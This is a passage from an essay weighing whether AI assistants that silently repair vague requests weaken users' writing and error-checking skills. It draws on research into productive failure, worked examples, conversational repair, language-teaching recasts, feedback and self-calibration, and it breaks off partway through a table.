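where θ is the capability of the AI model, s is the user's skill at writing prompts and x is the effort they put in. Each extra unit of effort improves the result by less than the one before, and costs the user k in time and trouble. The user does best by continuing until another unit is no longer worth its cost, which gives

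x* = ln(θs / k) / (θs).

The researchers describe effort as rising with capability, but their formula implies this only until θs is about 2.7 times k, where the result reaches 63% of perfect quality. After that, effort falls. The table below uses invented values, with a skill of 1 and a cost of 0.1.

| Capability (θ) | Best effort (x*) | Quality of the result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 2.7 | 0.33 |
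| 0.27 | 3.7 | 0.63 |
| 0.50 | 3.2 | 0.80 |
| 1.00 | 2.3 | 0.90 |

Careful prompts make little difference with a very poor tool. A somewhat better tool can use the detail, so providing more helps. An excellent tool produces a good result from a brief request, and more detail adds little. This could explain why people wrote longer prompts for DALL-E 3, which still struggled to match a picture, and less detailed ones for ChatGPT in 2025, which could write most letters easily, but nobody has measured where either case falls in this progression.

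In the formula, skill (s) is fixed, so a user who puts in less effort (x) this year is just as skilled next year. The case against silent repair is that skill falls when effort stays low for long enough, and the formula has no term for that.

### What a short request says about ability

People also use fewer words as they come to understand each other. In a common type of experiment, one person describes a set of objects so that another can pick them out. *LVLMs are Bad at Overhearing Human Referential Communication* (2025) recounts that the first round takes the most time and words, and that later rounds with the same partner and objects get shorter. The speakers are relying on what they now share with their partner, so their shorter descriptions don't show that they couldn't give a stranger the longer ones.

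People also fit their wording to what they think a machine knows and can do, according to *Talking to...uh...um...Machines* (2025). *A model of rational interlocutors* (2026) describes work by Dunn and Cai (2025) in which participants typed descriptions for a partner presented as either a human or a computer. In one of three experiments, they gave the computer more unnecessary detail than they gave the human, such as "the *blue* square" when there was only one square on the screen. The other two experiments showed no such difference, and adding an adjective takes very little skill. Still, the one positive result fits the idea that people say more when they expect a listener to need more.

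The tenant's three words may therefore be efficient, and they may be only the start of the specifying. More than half of the prompts in Šekrst and Karlić's samples were later turns in a conversation. A tenant who reads the draft and types "mention that I called twice" gets the same kind of practice as the user who typed "I meant JavaScript", although noticing a gap in a draft is easier than thinking of everything in advance. If the tenant leaves the flat number out of a brief to a plumber, the plumber will not send back a draft to correct.

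We can't tell from conversation records alone whether a tenant can no longer write a full brief or just doesn't bother. Only a test like the brief to a stranger would show which, and none of these studies gave people one after a period with an assistant that guesses well. Hicke and Tomlinson, Zhu and colleagues, and Šekrst and Karlić had only what people typed to chatbots. In the DALL-E experiment, people used the same generator throughout. The replay ran their old prompts on the weaker generator, but they didn't write new ones for it.

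*Prompt Coach* (2026) comes closer because it tested an AI tutor that uses questions to teach software developers to write better prompts for coding assistants. Afterwards, the developers rated whether their prompt-writing had improved, how confident they felt and whether their new prompts could lead to better code. These ratings measure what the developers believed about their skill. To check whether they were right, the study would need to have them write a specification without the tutor.

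## What effort and failed attempts teach, and when they do not

An assistant that writes a good letter from three words saves the tenant some effort and probably a few bad letters. This harms the tenant's skills only if the effort or the bad letters would have taught them something. Psychologists have studied how people learn from effort and failure for decades, mostly with word lists, textbook passages and mathematics problems. People who struggled first learned more in some experiments and less in others.

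### Recalling, producing and guessing

One of the desirable difficulties is recalling something instead of rereading it. Roediger and Karpicke (2006), in *Test-Enhanced Learning*, had 180 students learn a short passage about the sun or sea otters over four periods. Some read it in all four. Others spent one or three of the periods writing down everything they could remember instead. The table shows the share of the passage's ideas that each group recalled in a final test, which half of the students took after five minutes and half after a week.

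| | After 5 minutes | After a week |
|---|---|---|
| Read four times | 83% | 40% |
| Read three times, recalled once | 78% | 56% |
| Read once, recalled three times | 71% | 61% |

Students who only read the passage did better on a test five minutes later than those who recalled it three times. A week later, the students who only read remembered the least, although they had expected to remember the most. They had read the passage about 14 times, while the students who recalled it three times had read it only three or four times. Nobody told the students what they had left out, so the advantage of recalling came from the recalling itself.

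Kornell and Bjork describe a related misjudgement, in which people don't recognize how much easier a problem seems once they have seen the answer. A tenant who reads the assistant's letter may believe they would have written a similar one.

People also remember a word better if they produce it themselves, which psychologists call the generation effect. In *The Generation Effect*, Slamecka and Graf (1978) gave students cards with pairs of words. Some students saw both words, such as "rapid" and "fast", while others saw "rapid" and the letter "f" and had to think of a synonym. Everyone said both words aloud. The clues were strong enough that students rarely produced a different word, so both groups had almost the same words to remember. The students who had produced the words later recognized more of them.

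In another of their experiments, with rhymes, students recognized about 17 percentage points more of the words they had produced than of the words they had read. They did no better on the first word in each pair, which they always read from the card. A different type of test did show some benefit for those first words, but the main gain was for the words students had produced. By analogy, a tenant who answers "since Tuesday" to a clarifying question may remember that answer better than the polite ending the assistant added, but may still not know that a complaint should include a date.

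In both of these experiments, people mostly succeeded at the tasks. The tenant's bad letters, however, would be errors, and many teachers have worried that people learn the errors they make. Kornell, Hays and Bjork (2009) tested this in *Unsuccessful retrieval attempts enhance subsequent learning*, using questions that people were almost certain to get wrong. Some were about invented events, such as "What peace treaty ended the Calumet War?" Others asked people to guess which loosely related word went with a cue, such as "mammal" for "whale".

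Scientific American's *The Pluses of Getting It Wrong*, which Roediger co-wrote, describes one of the word experiments, in which students either guessed for eight seconds and then saw the complete pair for five, or studied the complete pair for all thirteen. Guessing first improved recall by about 10 percent, both immediately and after an average of 38 hours, even though nearly all the guesses were wrong.

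In a similar experiment from the same article, students who tried to answer questions before reading an essay about vision did better on a later test than students who had extra time to read. Students who only memorized the questions scored in between, so exposure to the questions accounts for only part of the gain. The benefit may also be narrow. Hausman and Rhodes (2018), in *When Pretesting Fails to Enhance Learning*, describe it as a gain on questions repeated in the final test rather than better learning of the whole text.

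In these guessing experiments, people soon saw the right answer, and according to Scientific American, guessing helps only if they do. A tenant who sends an AI a vague request and gets a poor letter has also guessed wrong, but may never find out what a better request would have been.

### How productive failure works

Remembering a word is very different from working out what to tell a landlord. Research on productive failure is somewhat closer to the landlord case, because students get a complex problem and no method for solving it. In this teaching approach, developed by the learning scientist Manu Kapur, they attempt the problem, usually fail, and then learn the solution from a teacher. *Productive Failure* (Kapur and Roll, 2023) describes a 2012 experiment in which Kapur used the approach to teach standard deviation to 133 ninth-graders in Singapore.

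The students received the number of goals that three football strikers had scored in each of twenty years. They had forty minutes to invent a formula that would show which striker was the most consistent. These summary figures can be worked out from the list of goals:

| Striker | Average per year | Lowest and highest | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mike Arwen | 14 | 9 and 19 | 2.6 |
| Dave Backhand | 14 | 9 and 19 | 2.4 |
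| Ivan Right | 14 | 9 and 19 | 3.4 |

Kapur chose the numbers so that the obvious ideas would fail. Students who compared the averages got a three-way tie, and so did students who compared the gap between each striker's best and worst years. The students could see for themselves that these measures were inadequate, because the strikers' records differed in ways the measures did not capture. The groups produced about six solutions each, using averages, graphs and differences between years, but no group found the standard deviation or any other formula that worked.

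The teacher then compared the students' solutions with one another before teaching the standard method. Other classes, with the same teacher and the same four lessons, first learned the method from worked examples (problems with every step of the solution written out) and then worked on the strikers problem.

In a test the next day, the two groups were about equally good at calculating a standard deviation. Those who had failed first were better at explaining why the formula takes the form it does, and at adapting it to a related topic that nobody had taught them. Kapur and Roll argue that the failed attempts prepared the students for the lesson. A student who has tried to measure consistency and got a tie knows what problem the formula has to solve. Without that experience, a student may see only a list of steps.

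Kapur assigned whole classes to each order instead of assigning students at random, so existing differences between the classes may have contributed to the results. Students who produced more solutions also learned more, but this may be because more capable students did both.

A much larger body of evidence supports the same conclusion. *When Problem Solving Followed by Instruction Works* (Sinha and Kapur, 2021) combined 166 comparisons from 53 studies, with more than 12,000 participants. Students who tried problems before being taught outscored students who were taught first by 0.36 standard deviations (Hedges' *g*, 95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.51). If scores follow a bell curve, the average student in the problem-first group did better than about 64% of the other group. Where the lessons closely followed Kapur's design, the estimates of *g* ranged from 0.37 to 0.58. The results also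 varied with the students' grade, the length of the teaching, and whether students were assigned at random.

Kapur co-wrote this analysis of his own method, and the average covers very different kinds of lesson. The advantage was in understanding ideas and applying them to new problems, not in carrying out procedures. Some individual studies show no such advantage. In Loibl, Tillema and colleagues' *The effect of contrasting cases during problem solving* (2020), students taught first were better at procedures, and those taught later understood the concepts no better.

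Kapur and Roll also found productive failure less effective for skills that apply across subjects, and found little evidence outside science, technology, engineering and mathematics. They write that "not every failure is productive". A suitable problem has to allow several approaches and let students make some progress, and students have to be able to judge their own attempts.

### When teaching first works better

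A tenant writing their first formal letter has a lot to think about at once. They need to say what is wrong, when it started, whether they have called before, what they want and by when. These decisions affect one another. A friendly tone suits a first report but might be too weak after two ignored phone calls, and a firm deadline sounds odd if the letter never mentions those calls.

Cognitive load theory, developed by the psychologist John Sweller and others, predicts that beginners will learn little by struggling with a task like writing a complaint letter. People can process only about four pieces of new information at once, but this limit doesn't apply to knowledge they have already stored. Someone who has written many complaints already knows how to fit tone and history together, while a beginner has to work it out and may have no capacity left to notice what would make the letter better.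 According to the theory, beginners should therefore see worked examples before they try to solve problems.

In cognitive load theory, element interactivity is the number of pieces of information a learner has to consider together. *Problem-solving or Explicit Instruction* (Ashman, Kalyuga and Sweller, 2019) illustrates this with animals in a forest. A student can learn the animals' names one by one, so element interactivity is low. To predict what happens to the hawks if the slugs die out, the student also has to think about the thrushes that eat the slugs and the hawks that eat the thrushes. A student who already knows this food chain can answer easily, so the same question has lower element interactivity for an expert than for a beginner.

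Ashman and colleagues tested the two orders of teaching on Australian children aged about ten, who had to decide which light bulb was the most efficient. Suppose bulb A uses 30 joules of energy per second and gives out 15 as light, bulb B uses 20 and gives out 12, and bulb C uses 30 and gives out 12. Many children choose A because it gives out the most light, but B is the most efficient because it turns 60% of its energy into light.

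The researchers randomly assigned the children to spend 15 minutes on problems like this either before or after a 25-minute lesson. All the children had the same lesson at the same time, and those who weren't solving problems read about an unrelated topic. The second experiment used different children and added a step to the problems, which raised the number of interacting elements from eight to twelve. The children took the tests six days later in the first experiment and one day later in the second.

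| Average marks | Problems first | Lesson first | *d* in favour of lesson first |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, similar problems (out of 35) | 17.6 | 24.7 | 0.56 |
| First experiment, new kinds of problem (out of 28) | 8.3 | 11.4 | 0.47 |
| Second experiment, similar problems (out of 48) | 21.4 | 31.1 | 0.57 |
| Second experiment, new kinds of problem (out of 27) | 10.2 | 15.2 | 0.56 |

Chance could explain the second result, but the other three are hard to dismiss. In the second experiment, the children who had the lesson first scored almost 50% higher on both tests, including the one on new kinds of problems, where productive failure should have had an advantage.

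Ashman and colleagues also criticize the evidence for productive failure. Many of the studies changed more than the order of teaching, and in one the two groups had different teachers. When other researchers used the same worked example and problem but varied their order, the students who saw the example first did better every time.

The bulb experiments have a cleaner design than Kapur's classroom study, but they omit part of his method. Although the lesson covered common wrong answers, the teacher did not compare the children's own attempts with one another or with the correct solution. The children's age also matters because, according to Tech & Learning's *Study: Productive Failure a Success in Education*, second and fifth graders did not get the same advantage as older students from solving problems first. The bulb experiments are therefore good evidence against making ten-year-olds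 struggle with a complicated procedure, but weaker evidence about older students learning a concept.

Element interactivity, the complexity that comes from having to consider several parts of the material at once, may explain more of the conflict. In *When instructional guidance is needed*, Chen, Kalyuga and Sweller (2016) proposed that it explains why producing answers helps in some experiments and studying worked examples helps in others. According to Ashman and colleagues, people in experiments by the same three researchers learned simple material better by producing the answers and complex material better from worked examples. In *Instructional sequences in science teaching*, Zhang and Sweller (2024) suggested that science teachers consider both the complexity of the material and the students' expertise when deciding how to use investigations.

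Worked examples also become less helpful as people learn, until practice on problems teaches them more. Researchers call this the expertise reversal effect. A tenant who has never written to a landlord may therefore learn more from a finished letter than from an hour of failed drafts, while a paralegal who drafts letters all day would probably learn more by writing one.

This supports silent repair, because the finished letter is a worked example. The tenant can see how to open, state the problem and ask for a date. But they have to study the letter to learn from it, and the assistant gives them no reason to do so before they send it.

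The letter is also an example of only one of the three abilities, because it shows the tenant a good letter but not a good request. A worked example of a request would put "email landlord heating" next to a fuller version that gave the date the heating failed, the earlier calls and the deadline. DALL-E 3 wrote fuller versions of its users' requests but didn't show users those versions, so they could not learn from them.

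### The assistance dilemma

Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven faced this conflict in their work on Cognitive Tutors, programs that teach subjects such as algebra with step-by-step feedback and hints. If a tutor gives too much help, the student may not do the thinking, and if it gives too little, the student may get stuck. In 2007, they called this problem the "assistance dilemma" and described it as fundamental and still open.

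They did not expect either side to win. LearnLab's *Assistance dilemma* sets out their view that researchers need to specify the different dimensions of help and find the best level of each. The best level depends on what the student is supposed to learn and what they already know.

Experiments since then have identified some of the factors, including age, the complexity of the material, and whether the aim is to understand a concept or carry out a procedure. They have not produced a rule for how much help a tutor should give a particular student with a particular problem. Chen and Kalyuga (2019), in *Exploring factors influencing the effectiveness of explicit instruction*, reviewed both lines of research and still wrote only that element interactivity *may* affect which order works better.

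The problem is harder for a general-purpose assistant than for a Cognitive Tutor, which has a syllabus and uses each student's performance to choose the next exercise. The request "email landlord heating" doesn't show whether the tenant wants to learn anything or how much experience they have writing formal letters. A paralegal and a complete beginner could both type it, and the same question could teach the beginner something but only delay the paralegal. This makes it difficult to add learning to the formula for when a question is worth asking.

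### Whether a vague request is a failed attempt

The argument for letting vague requests fail draws on the idea of productive failure, which requires a real attempt, a gap the learner can see, and teaching afterwards. The table compares what different assistants would offer the tenant, including one that follows requests literally.

| What the assistant does | Attempt by the tenant | Gap the tenant can see | Teaching afterwards |
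|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the words literally | Three words, then perhaps a fuller version | Sometimes | None |
| Asks a clarifying question | Three words, then the missing fact | Yes, because the assistant points to it | None, unless it explains why the fact matters |
| Repairs the request silently | Three words | No | A finished letter |
| Repairs the request visibly | Three words | Yes, if the tenant reads the note | A finished letter and the assumption behind it |

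Kapur's students worked for forty minutes on something they didn't know how to do, whereas the tenant knows when the heating failed and typed three words because three words are usually enough. If the letter has too little detail, the tenant learns that this assistant needs more information, but doesn't discover a limit to their own understanding. People who try to be thorough and still leave out what matters are more like Kapur's students. Examples are the people who wrote 74-word descriptions of a photograph and the junior researchers who kept rewording their questions.

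Many short requests are therefore more like the memory experiments than like productive failure. The tenant misses out on practice in producing the details, rather than on the experience of failing. That practice could still be valuable, but Slamecka and Graf measured memory for single words, and Roediger and Karpicke measured memory for a passage. Neither pair tested whether people remember to include a date without being asked.

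A literal-minded assistant might return a letter that says only "I am writing about the heating," which is obviously too little. But if the tenant asks for a complaint and forgets to mention the two earlier phone calls, the letter will look complete, and the tenant will learn nothing from the omission. Kapur's strikers all had the same average and range so that students would notice when those measures failed, whereas nobody has designed the tenant's task to make omissions noticeable.

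The tenant also has to realize that the request was at fault. If they instead conclude that the assistant is bad at writing letters, as some chatbot users may after a mediocre summary, they will change assistants or give up.

An assistant that only replies "I don't understand" makes the task harder without teaching the user how to word a request. A user may eventually find wording that works, as some users of older voice assistants did, but without knowing why it works. In Kapur's lessons, a teacher explained the solution, and in the guessing experiments, people saw the right answer. This assistant provides neither an explanation nor the right answer, so these studies give little reason to expect that its users will get better at writing requests.

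A clarifying question avoids the friction, and early help does not necessarily reduce learning. *From problem-solving to sensemaking* (2021), a meta-analysis of 118 comparisons, found no significant difference in later learning between students who had guidance during their first attempt and those who had none (*g* = −0.08, 95% confidence interval −0.20 to 0.04). But students who get guidance may still have to work out most of the problem themselves, whereas the tenant only has to supply the missing fact when asked a clarifying question.

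People may not need to make the mistake themselves. In *Preparatory effects of problem solving versus studying examples prior to instruction* (2021), some students watched another person go through the whole process of productive failure instead of struggling with the problem. Among the students who watched, those who already knew more learned more from the lesson that followed, while prior knowledge made no difference for students who struggled themselves. A visible repair similarly lets the tenant see what went wrong without ending up with a bad letter. But seeing a repair takes much less time than watching someone work through a problem, and no lesson follows.

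The limits that Kapur and Roll describe also apply to learning to make requests. Productive failure did less well with general skills than with specific concepts such as the standard deviation. Working out what another person needs to know is more like a general skill, because it is useful in almost every subject. It is also mostly outside the scientific and mathematical subjects where researchers have tested the method.

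Even in those subjects, Kapur and Roll advise teachers to save productive failure for three to five important ideas each semester. In request-writing, the idea that a reader knows only what the writer has told them might deserve such a lesson. Students could write instructions for a classmate who follows them exactly as written, compare the results, and then learn from a teacher how to spot what a reader won't know. They would get to try, see what they left out, and be taught how to fix it, while a tenant can't count on any of this from an assistant that takes "email landlord heating" literally.

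## Noticing and correcting one's own errors

Suppose a tenant writes that the heating failed on "Tuesday 4 November", but 4 November was a Wednesday. Correcting the mistake takes four steps: noticing that the day and date don't match, working out which is wrong, fixing it, and checking that the new version is true. Anyone with a calendar can notice the mismatch, but only the tenant knows whether the heating failed on Tuesday the 3rd or Wednesday the 4th.

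An assistant can take over most of these steps. The table compares a letter in which the assistant changes the date to "Wednesday 4 November" without saying so, the same letter with a note about the change, and a reply that asks the tenant to recheck the date.

| Step | Silent repair | Visible repair | Cue to try again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the mismatch | Assistant | Assistant | Assistant |
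| Locate the cause | Assistant | Assistant | Tenant |
| Produce the fix | Assistant | Assistant | Tenant |
| Check it | Tenant, if they happen to notice the new date | Tenant, if they read the note | Tenant |

The assistant detects the error in all three cases. A tenant who always gets a cue may become good at fixing dates but still never notice a wrong one unprompted.

Silent repair can also make an error harder to find. If a tenant's letter says the heating failed on "Tuesday 4 November", but the 4th is a Wednesday, the tenant or the landlord could notice the contradiction. An AI that changes the day to Wednesday removes the contradiction, but the date is still wrong if the heating failed on Tuesday the 3rd. The tenant can then catch the error only by comparing the letter with their own memory.

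### How people handle errors in conversation

In *The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation*, Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks (1977) studied recordings of everyday talk and found that speakers corrected their own words far more often than listeners corrected them. Speakers usually caught the problem before finishing their turn. One, for example, began to say "the bell" and changed it to "the doorbell".

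Listeners contributed to this pattern by rarely interrupting to point out a problem. They often waited a moment after the speaker finished, which gave the speaker another chance to catch it. When they did step in, they usually showed where the problem was and left the speaker to fix it, even if they knew the answer. In one recording, Ken mentions a "waider" and Al only repeats the word as a question. Ken changes it to "waitress", and Al's reply shows that he had known the right word.

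Some of the listeners' cues located the problem more precisely than others. "Huh?" shows only that something went wrong, while "Who?" narrows it to a person. Repeating part of the sentence narrows it further, and a listener who asks "You mean Manhattan?" proposes an answer. Listeners tended to use the most precise cue they could, and sometimes broke off a vague cue to give a more precise one. When they corrected a speaker outright, they often softened the correction with a phrase such as "I think" or turned it into a joke.

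But people don't always point out each other's errors. Schegloff and colleagues note that a listener who understands a sentence well enough to correct it also understands it well enough to answer, and that listeners overwhelmingly just answer. A friend who hears "Tuesday 4 November" may work out the right date and say nothing, much as an assistant would. Unlike the friend, though, the assistant also replaces the tenant's words in a letter that the tenant then sends.

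The researchers noted one apparent exception to the rule that listeners leave corrections to the speaker. Parents seem to correct their children more freely, and people may do the same with anyone who is still learning. The researchers based this on passing observation and a small amount of recorded talk. They suggested that such correction is temporary, because a competent speaker must be able to monitor and correct their own speech. An assistant that silently repairs requests, by contrast, will correct a user's thousandth request as readily as the first.

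### Recasts and prompts in language teaching

The closest human parallel to silent repair is the recast, in which a language teacher restates what a learner said in corrected form. In one lesson, a pupil said "l'eau érable" (maple water), and the teacher replied "l'eau d'érable" and added "C'est bien" ("That's good"). The pupil heard the right form but also praise, and may not have realized there was a mistake.

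In language research, a "prompt" is a cue to try again that doesn't contain the answer, not the text people type to an AI. During a class discussion of formal and informal letters, a student referred to "the thing at the bottom". The teacher, Serge, repeated the phrase, which gave the student the push they needed to use a term they already knew, "the final closing".

Both examples come from *Corrective Feedback and Learner Uptake* (Lyster and Ranta, 1997). Apart from Serge's class, which came from earlier work, the study used 18.3 hours of recordings from four primary classrooms near Montreal, where mostly English-speaking children learned subjects such as science in French. The researchers recorded how teachers responded to errors and what pupils did next. They counted any reaction to the correction as uptake, and as repair if the pupil or a classmate produced the correct form.

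| Teacher's response | Times used | Uptake | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recast | 375 | 31% | 18% |
| Drawing out the answer ("How do we say that in French?") | 94 | 100% | 46% |
| Asking for clarification ("Pardon?") | 73 | 88% | 27% |
| Comment or question about the language ("Is it feminine?") | 58 | 86% | 45% |
| Explicit correction ("You should say...") | 50 | 50% | 36% |
| Repeating the error | 36 | 78% | 31% |

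Teachers used recasts more than all the other responses combined, but pupils seldom reacted to them. When pupils did repair an error after a recast, they always did it by repeating the teacher's words. The teachers also repeated sentences that were already correct, to show approval or build on them, so pupils could not easily tell whether a restatement was a correction.

These figures don't show that pupils learned less from recasts. More uptake is expected after prompts because, unlike recasts, they call for an answer. In about three-quarters of the cases where a correction led to no uptake, the teacher had carried on with the lesson, so the pupil had no chance to respond. Lyster and Ranta called any claim about learning speculative because they had recorded only the pupils' next turn. In *Interactional Feedback and Instructional Counterbalance*, Lyster and Mori also found that classrooms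 differed, with most repairs following prompts in French immersion classes and recasts in Japanese ones.

Later experiments tested whether learners improved. *Oral Feedback in Classroom SLA* (Lyster and Saito, 2010) combined 15 classroom studies, covering 827 learners in total. The table shows how much learners who received each type of correction outscored those who received none.

| Type of correction | Effect size (*d*) | 95% confidence interval |
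|---|---|---|
| Recasts | 0.53 | 0.32 to 0.74 |
| Prompts | 0.83 | 0.56 to 1.10 |
| Explicit correction | 0.84 | 0.57 to 1.11 |

Students clearly learned something from recasts, even though pupils in the Montreal classrooms had rarely reacted to them. The estimated effect of prompts is larger, but the confidence intervals overlap. Prompts were clearly more effective only when the researchers measured each group's improvement from its own starting point (an effect size of 1.14, against 0.70 for recasts). The effects of correction as a whole were no weaker in tests two to six weeks later.

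Explicit correction is the closest of the three to visible repair, because the teacher supplies the answer and makes clear that the learner was wrong. It did as well as prompts in this comparison, which suggests that people can learn from a correction without producing it themselves, provided they know there was an error. But in four of the six studies of explicit correction, the teachers led learners into making an error, wrote the wrong form on the board, crossed it out, wrote the right one and explained it. A line above the tenant's letter that says "I changed Tuesday to Wednesday" is much easier to skip than that lesson.

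The more recent *Effects of Form-Focused Practice and Feedback* (Mifka-Profozic, Behney and colleagues, 2023) found no advantage for either recasts or prompts. It repeated an earlier experiment on the English past tense with teenagers in Bosnia and Italy, using a plan publicly registered in advance. Some classes received recasts, some prompts, and control classes did the same kind of practice without correction. Spoken scores rose over time in all the groups at both sites, and the corrected groups did no better overall than the controls. The groups were small, with 12 to 29 students in the spoken tests. There was also little to correct in Italy, where the students who received prompts made only 40 errors across the four practice activities. The study therefore can't rule out a modest benefit from correction, but it suggests that practice accounts for some of the improvement teachers might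 credit to their corrections.

Researchers also disagree about whether to compare recasts and prompts at all. Goo and Mackey argued that the two are different kinds of thing and that the studies comparing them have serious design flaws. Lyster and Ranta disputed this in a reply.

Part of the conflict may come from differences in what learners already know. A prompt works only if the learner can find the right form once they know something is wrong. Schenck (2022) combined 13 studies and found that, for complex grammar unlike anything in the learner's first language, recasts had larger effects than the less explicit kinds of prompt. This fits research on worked examples, in which beginners learned complicated material better after someone had shown them how to do it.

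Similarly, a hint would help the tenant correct some mistakes but not others. "Check the date" is enough to get them to fix the date, because they know when the heating failed. "Is anything missing?" won't help a tenant who doesn't know that a complaint should set a deadline. They would learn more from seeing a deadline in a finished letter, if they noticed it.

Silent repair is harder to notice than a recast. Mifka-Profozic and colleagues say that to benefit from a recast, a learner must notice a difference between the teacher's version and their own, understand where it comes from and how to correct it, and take the corrected version into their own knowledge of the language. A good recast comes immediately after the learner's sentence and differs from it by a word or two. The tenant typed three words and received a whole letter, so nearly everything in the letter differs from the request.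 Evidence that learners benefit from recasts is therefore only weak evidence that users learn from silent repair.

### Feedback during physical practice

Research on movement skills raises the opposite worry, that people can receive too much information about their errors. If someone throws balls at a target they can't see and a coach calls out how far off each throw was, they can use that number to adjust the next throw and will improve quickly. But they may pay less attention to how each throw felt, and will then have little to go on when the coach leaves.

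The guidance hypothesis, as Winstein, Pohl and Lewthwaite state it in *Effects of physical guidance and knowledge of results on motor learning*, is that feedback helps people learn when they use it to reduce their errors and harms learning when they come to rely on it. Winstein and Schmidt's experiments, published in 1990, are the usual evidence that constant feedback improves people's performance during practice but worsens their later performance without it. One proposed reason is that constant feedback weakens people's ability to detect their own errors.

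The evidence that less frequent feedback improves learning is mixed, though the idea is popular. Marschall, Bund and Wiemeyer (2007) listed several experiments in which people who received feedback on every attempt learned just as well as those who received it less often, including Winstein and Schmidt's own first experiment. In a 2022 meta-analysis, McKay and colleagues questioned whether reducing feedback improves learning at all.

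Learning complex movements may even require frequent feedback. In *Frequent feedback enhances complex motor skill learning*, 27 people practised a complex task for two days. One group received feedback on the timing of their force during every attempt, another during half of their attempts, and a third during none. On the third day, everyone did the task without feedback. The group that had received feedback every time performed better than the group that had received none, and the group that had received it half the time fell in between. According to the guidance hypothesis, less feedback should have led to better performance.

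None of these schedules is quite like silent repair, in which the tenant never hears about the errors. An assistant that adds a note to every letter is more like the coach who tells the thrower about every error, and the mixed results give little reason to fear that such notes would do harm. Silent repair is more like physical guidance, in which a person or device steers the learner's movement so that the error never happens. Winstein and colleagues compared physical guidance with telling people their results, and concluded that their findings supported the guidance hypothesis. The comparison with silent repair is imperfect, though, because a steered learner still makes the movement, while the tenant doesn't write the letter.

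### Spelling and grammar checkers

Spell checkers brought automatic error correction to everyday writing long before chatbots. A red underline works like a prompt because it shows where the error is and leaves the writer to fix it, although the menu of suggestions often supplies the answer. Autocorrect replaces the word, sometimes before the writer has seen the mistake.

Underlining some words may also affect how people read the words that aren't underlined. If three words in the tenant's letter are underlined, the tenant may fix them, assume the rest is correct, and send a letter that says "the boiler is now working" instead of "not working". A basic spelling checker can't catch this mistake, because "now" is a real word.

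Galletta and colleagues (2005) compared how well people proofread with checking software on and off. They found that the software could make proofreading worse, even for people with strong verbal skills, who had the most to lose because they were good at finding errors without help. But some people with learning disabilities could never realistically find every error alone.

The experiment measured what people missed while the software was running, not whether they had lost the ability to spell or proofread. Someone who ignores words without underlines might read every word carefully if the checker were off. Only a test comparing long-time users with similar non-users, both working without a checker, could show whether checkers weaken the skill itself.

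A current AI assistant would probably catch "now working", because it doesn't fit the rest of the letter. The remaining errors will be ones that fit the context, such as a plausible but wrong date. They will also be rarer, so a tenant who reads carefully will usually find none and may conclude that careful reading is a waste of time.

### Checking claims with and without AI

Checking whether a claim is true, like checking a letter, requires the reader to notice that something may be wrong and find out what, although the error in a claim is usually someone else's. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) reviews studies of people who checked claims with AI and proposes a way to tell whether the help changes what they can do later.

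The proposal separates two easily confused differences. Tool-removal cost is how much better people do with the AI than without it on a given day, after a period of practice. The epistemic transfer effect is how much better or worse people who practised with the AI later do without it, compared with people who practised in another way. One of Trattner's invented examples shows why both are needed.

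| What people did earlier | Later accuracy without AI |
|---|---|
| Checked claims with AI | 70% |
| Checked claims without AI | 70% |
| Did something unrelated | 60% |

If people in the first group also scored 20 percentage points higher on claims where they had the AI than on claims where they did not, the gap would reflect what the AI adds to their own ability, not a loss of skill. They learned as much as the people who practised without AI, and ended up 10 points better than those who did not practise.

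In a four-week study by Rani and colleagues (2026), which Trattner summarizes, AI help immediately improved people's judgments of claims. Their accuracy before receiving help didn't detectably improve from session to session, and their accuracy on new items just after using the AI fell over the weeks. People checking less for themselves could explain that decline, but so could boredom with the task, because the study didn't follow a group without AI over the same weeks.

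Help can also worsen people's judgment while they are using it. DeVerna and colleagues (2024) found that imperfect fact-checks from a language model could make people worse at telling true headlines from false ones. People who accept the model's verdict without checking the claim against other sources miss a chance to catch its mistakes.

Some other studies found no harm or even a benefit. Karny and colleagues (2024) found that people did better on a decision-making task with AI, with no later loss of skill but no lasting gain either. Buçinca and colleagues (2025) compared two kinds of AI explanation in a task about recommending exercise. One explained only the AI's choice, while the other, a contrastive explanation, compared that choice with the one a person might otherwise have made. People who had received contrastive explanations did better on their own immediately afterwards. Contrastive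 explanations show how the two answers differ, which learners need from a recast but often don't get.

Trattner proposes comparing an assistant that gives its verdict immediately with one that first shows the evidence and asks for the user's judgement. Both groups of users would eventually see the same verdict and explanation, but the second group could compare the AI's verdict with their own and might discover that they were wrong. Trattner warns that requiring a judgement doesn't ensure that people read the evidence, since they can click anything to get to the answer. In a two-wave study that Trattner uses as an illustration, the later difference between the two designs remained uncertain.

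### Misjudging one's own ability

People need some idea of how good they are at a task to decide when to accept help. Researchers can measure this by asking people how likely they are to be right and comparing the answers with the results. One measure is the Brier score, the average of

(p − Y)²,

where *p* is the probability a person gives and *Y* is 1 if they were right and 0 if they were wrong. Lower scores are better. Suppose a tenant is 90% sure that each of ten letters is free of errors, but only seven are. The tenant's score is

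0.7 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.25.

If the tenant had said 70% each time, the score would have been 0.21. The letters would have been no better, but the tenant would have had a more accurate idea of how many needed rechecking.

AI can improve people's results without improving their ability to judge their own work. Fernandes and colleagues found that people who solved reasoning problems with AI scored better but were poor at assessing how well they had done. This resembles the earlier finding that a problem seems easier once people have seen the answer. A tenant who writes a letter with an AI assistant can't easily tell how much they contributed to its quality.

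In 2025, Lee and colleagues surveyed 319 knowledge workers about their use of generative AI. Those who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking, while those who were more confident in themselves reported more. These are self-reports, and Trattner notes that reporting less effort doesn't show that someone has lost a skill. Workers may also think less about a task because the AI is good at it. And if people are as bad at judging their work with AI as Fernandes and colleagues found, their reports of how much they think may be inaccurate too.

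Still, the survey suggests that not every kind of overconfidence increases reliance. A tenant who overrates their writing may use an assistant less, but one who overrates their ability to spot errors is more likely to use it too much, because when they find no errors they will assume there are none.

Suppose that 20 of every 100 letters from the assistant contain an error and that the tenant finds five of them. If they believe they catch every error, they will conclude that the assistant makes mistakes in 5% of letters, and they won't know that 15 of the letters they sent were wrong. They could then reasonably decide to let the assistant handle more important letters, such as one about a deposit.

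Now suppose the tenant reads less carefully over the next year and finds only a tenth of the errors. If the assistant still makes errors at the same rate, the tenant finds two per 100 letters instead of five.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Letters with an error, per 100 | 20 | 20 |
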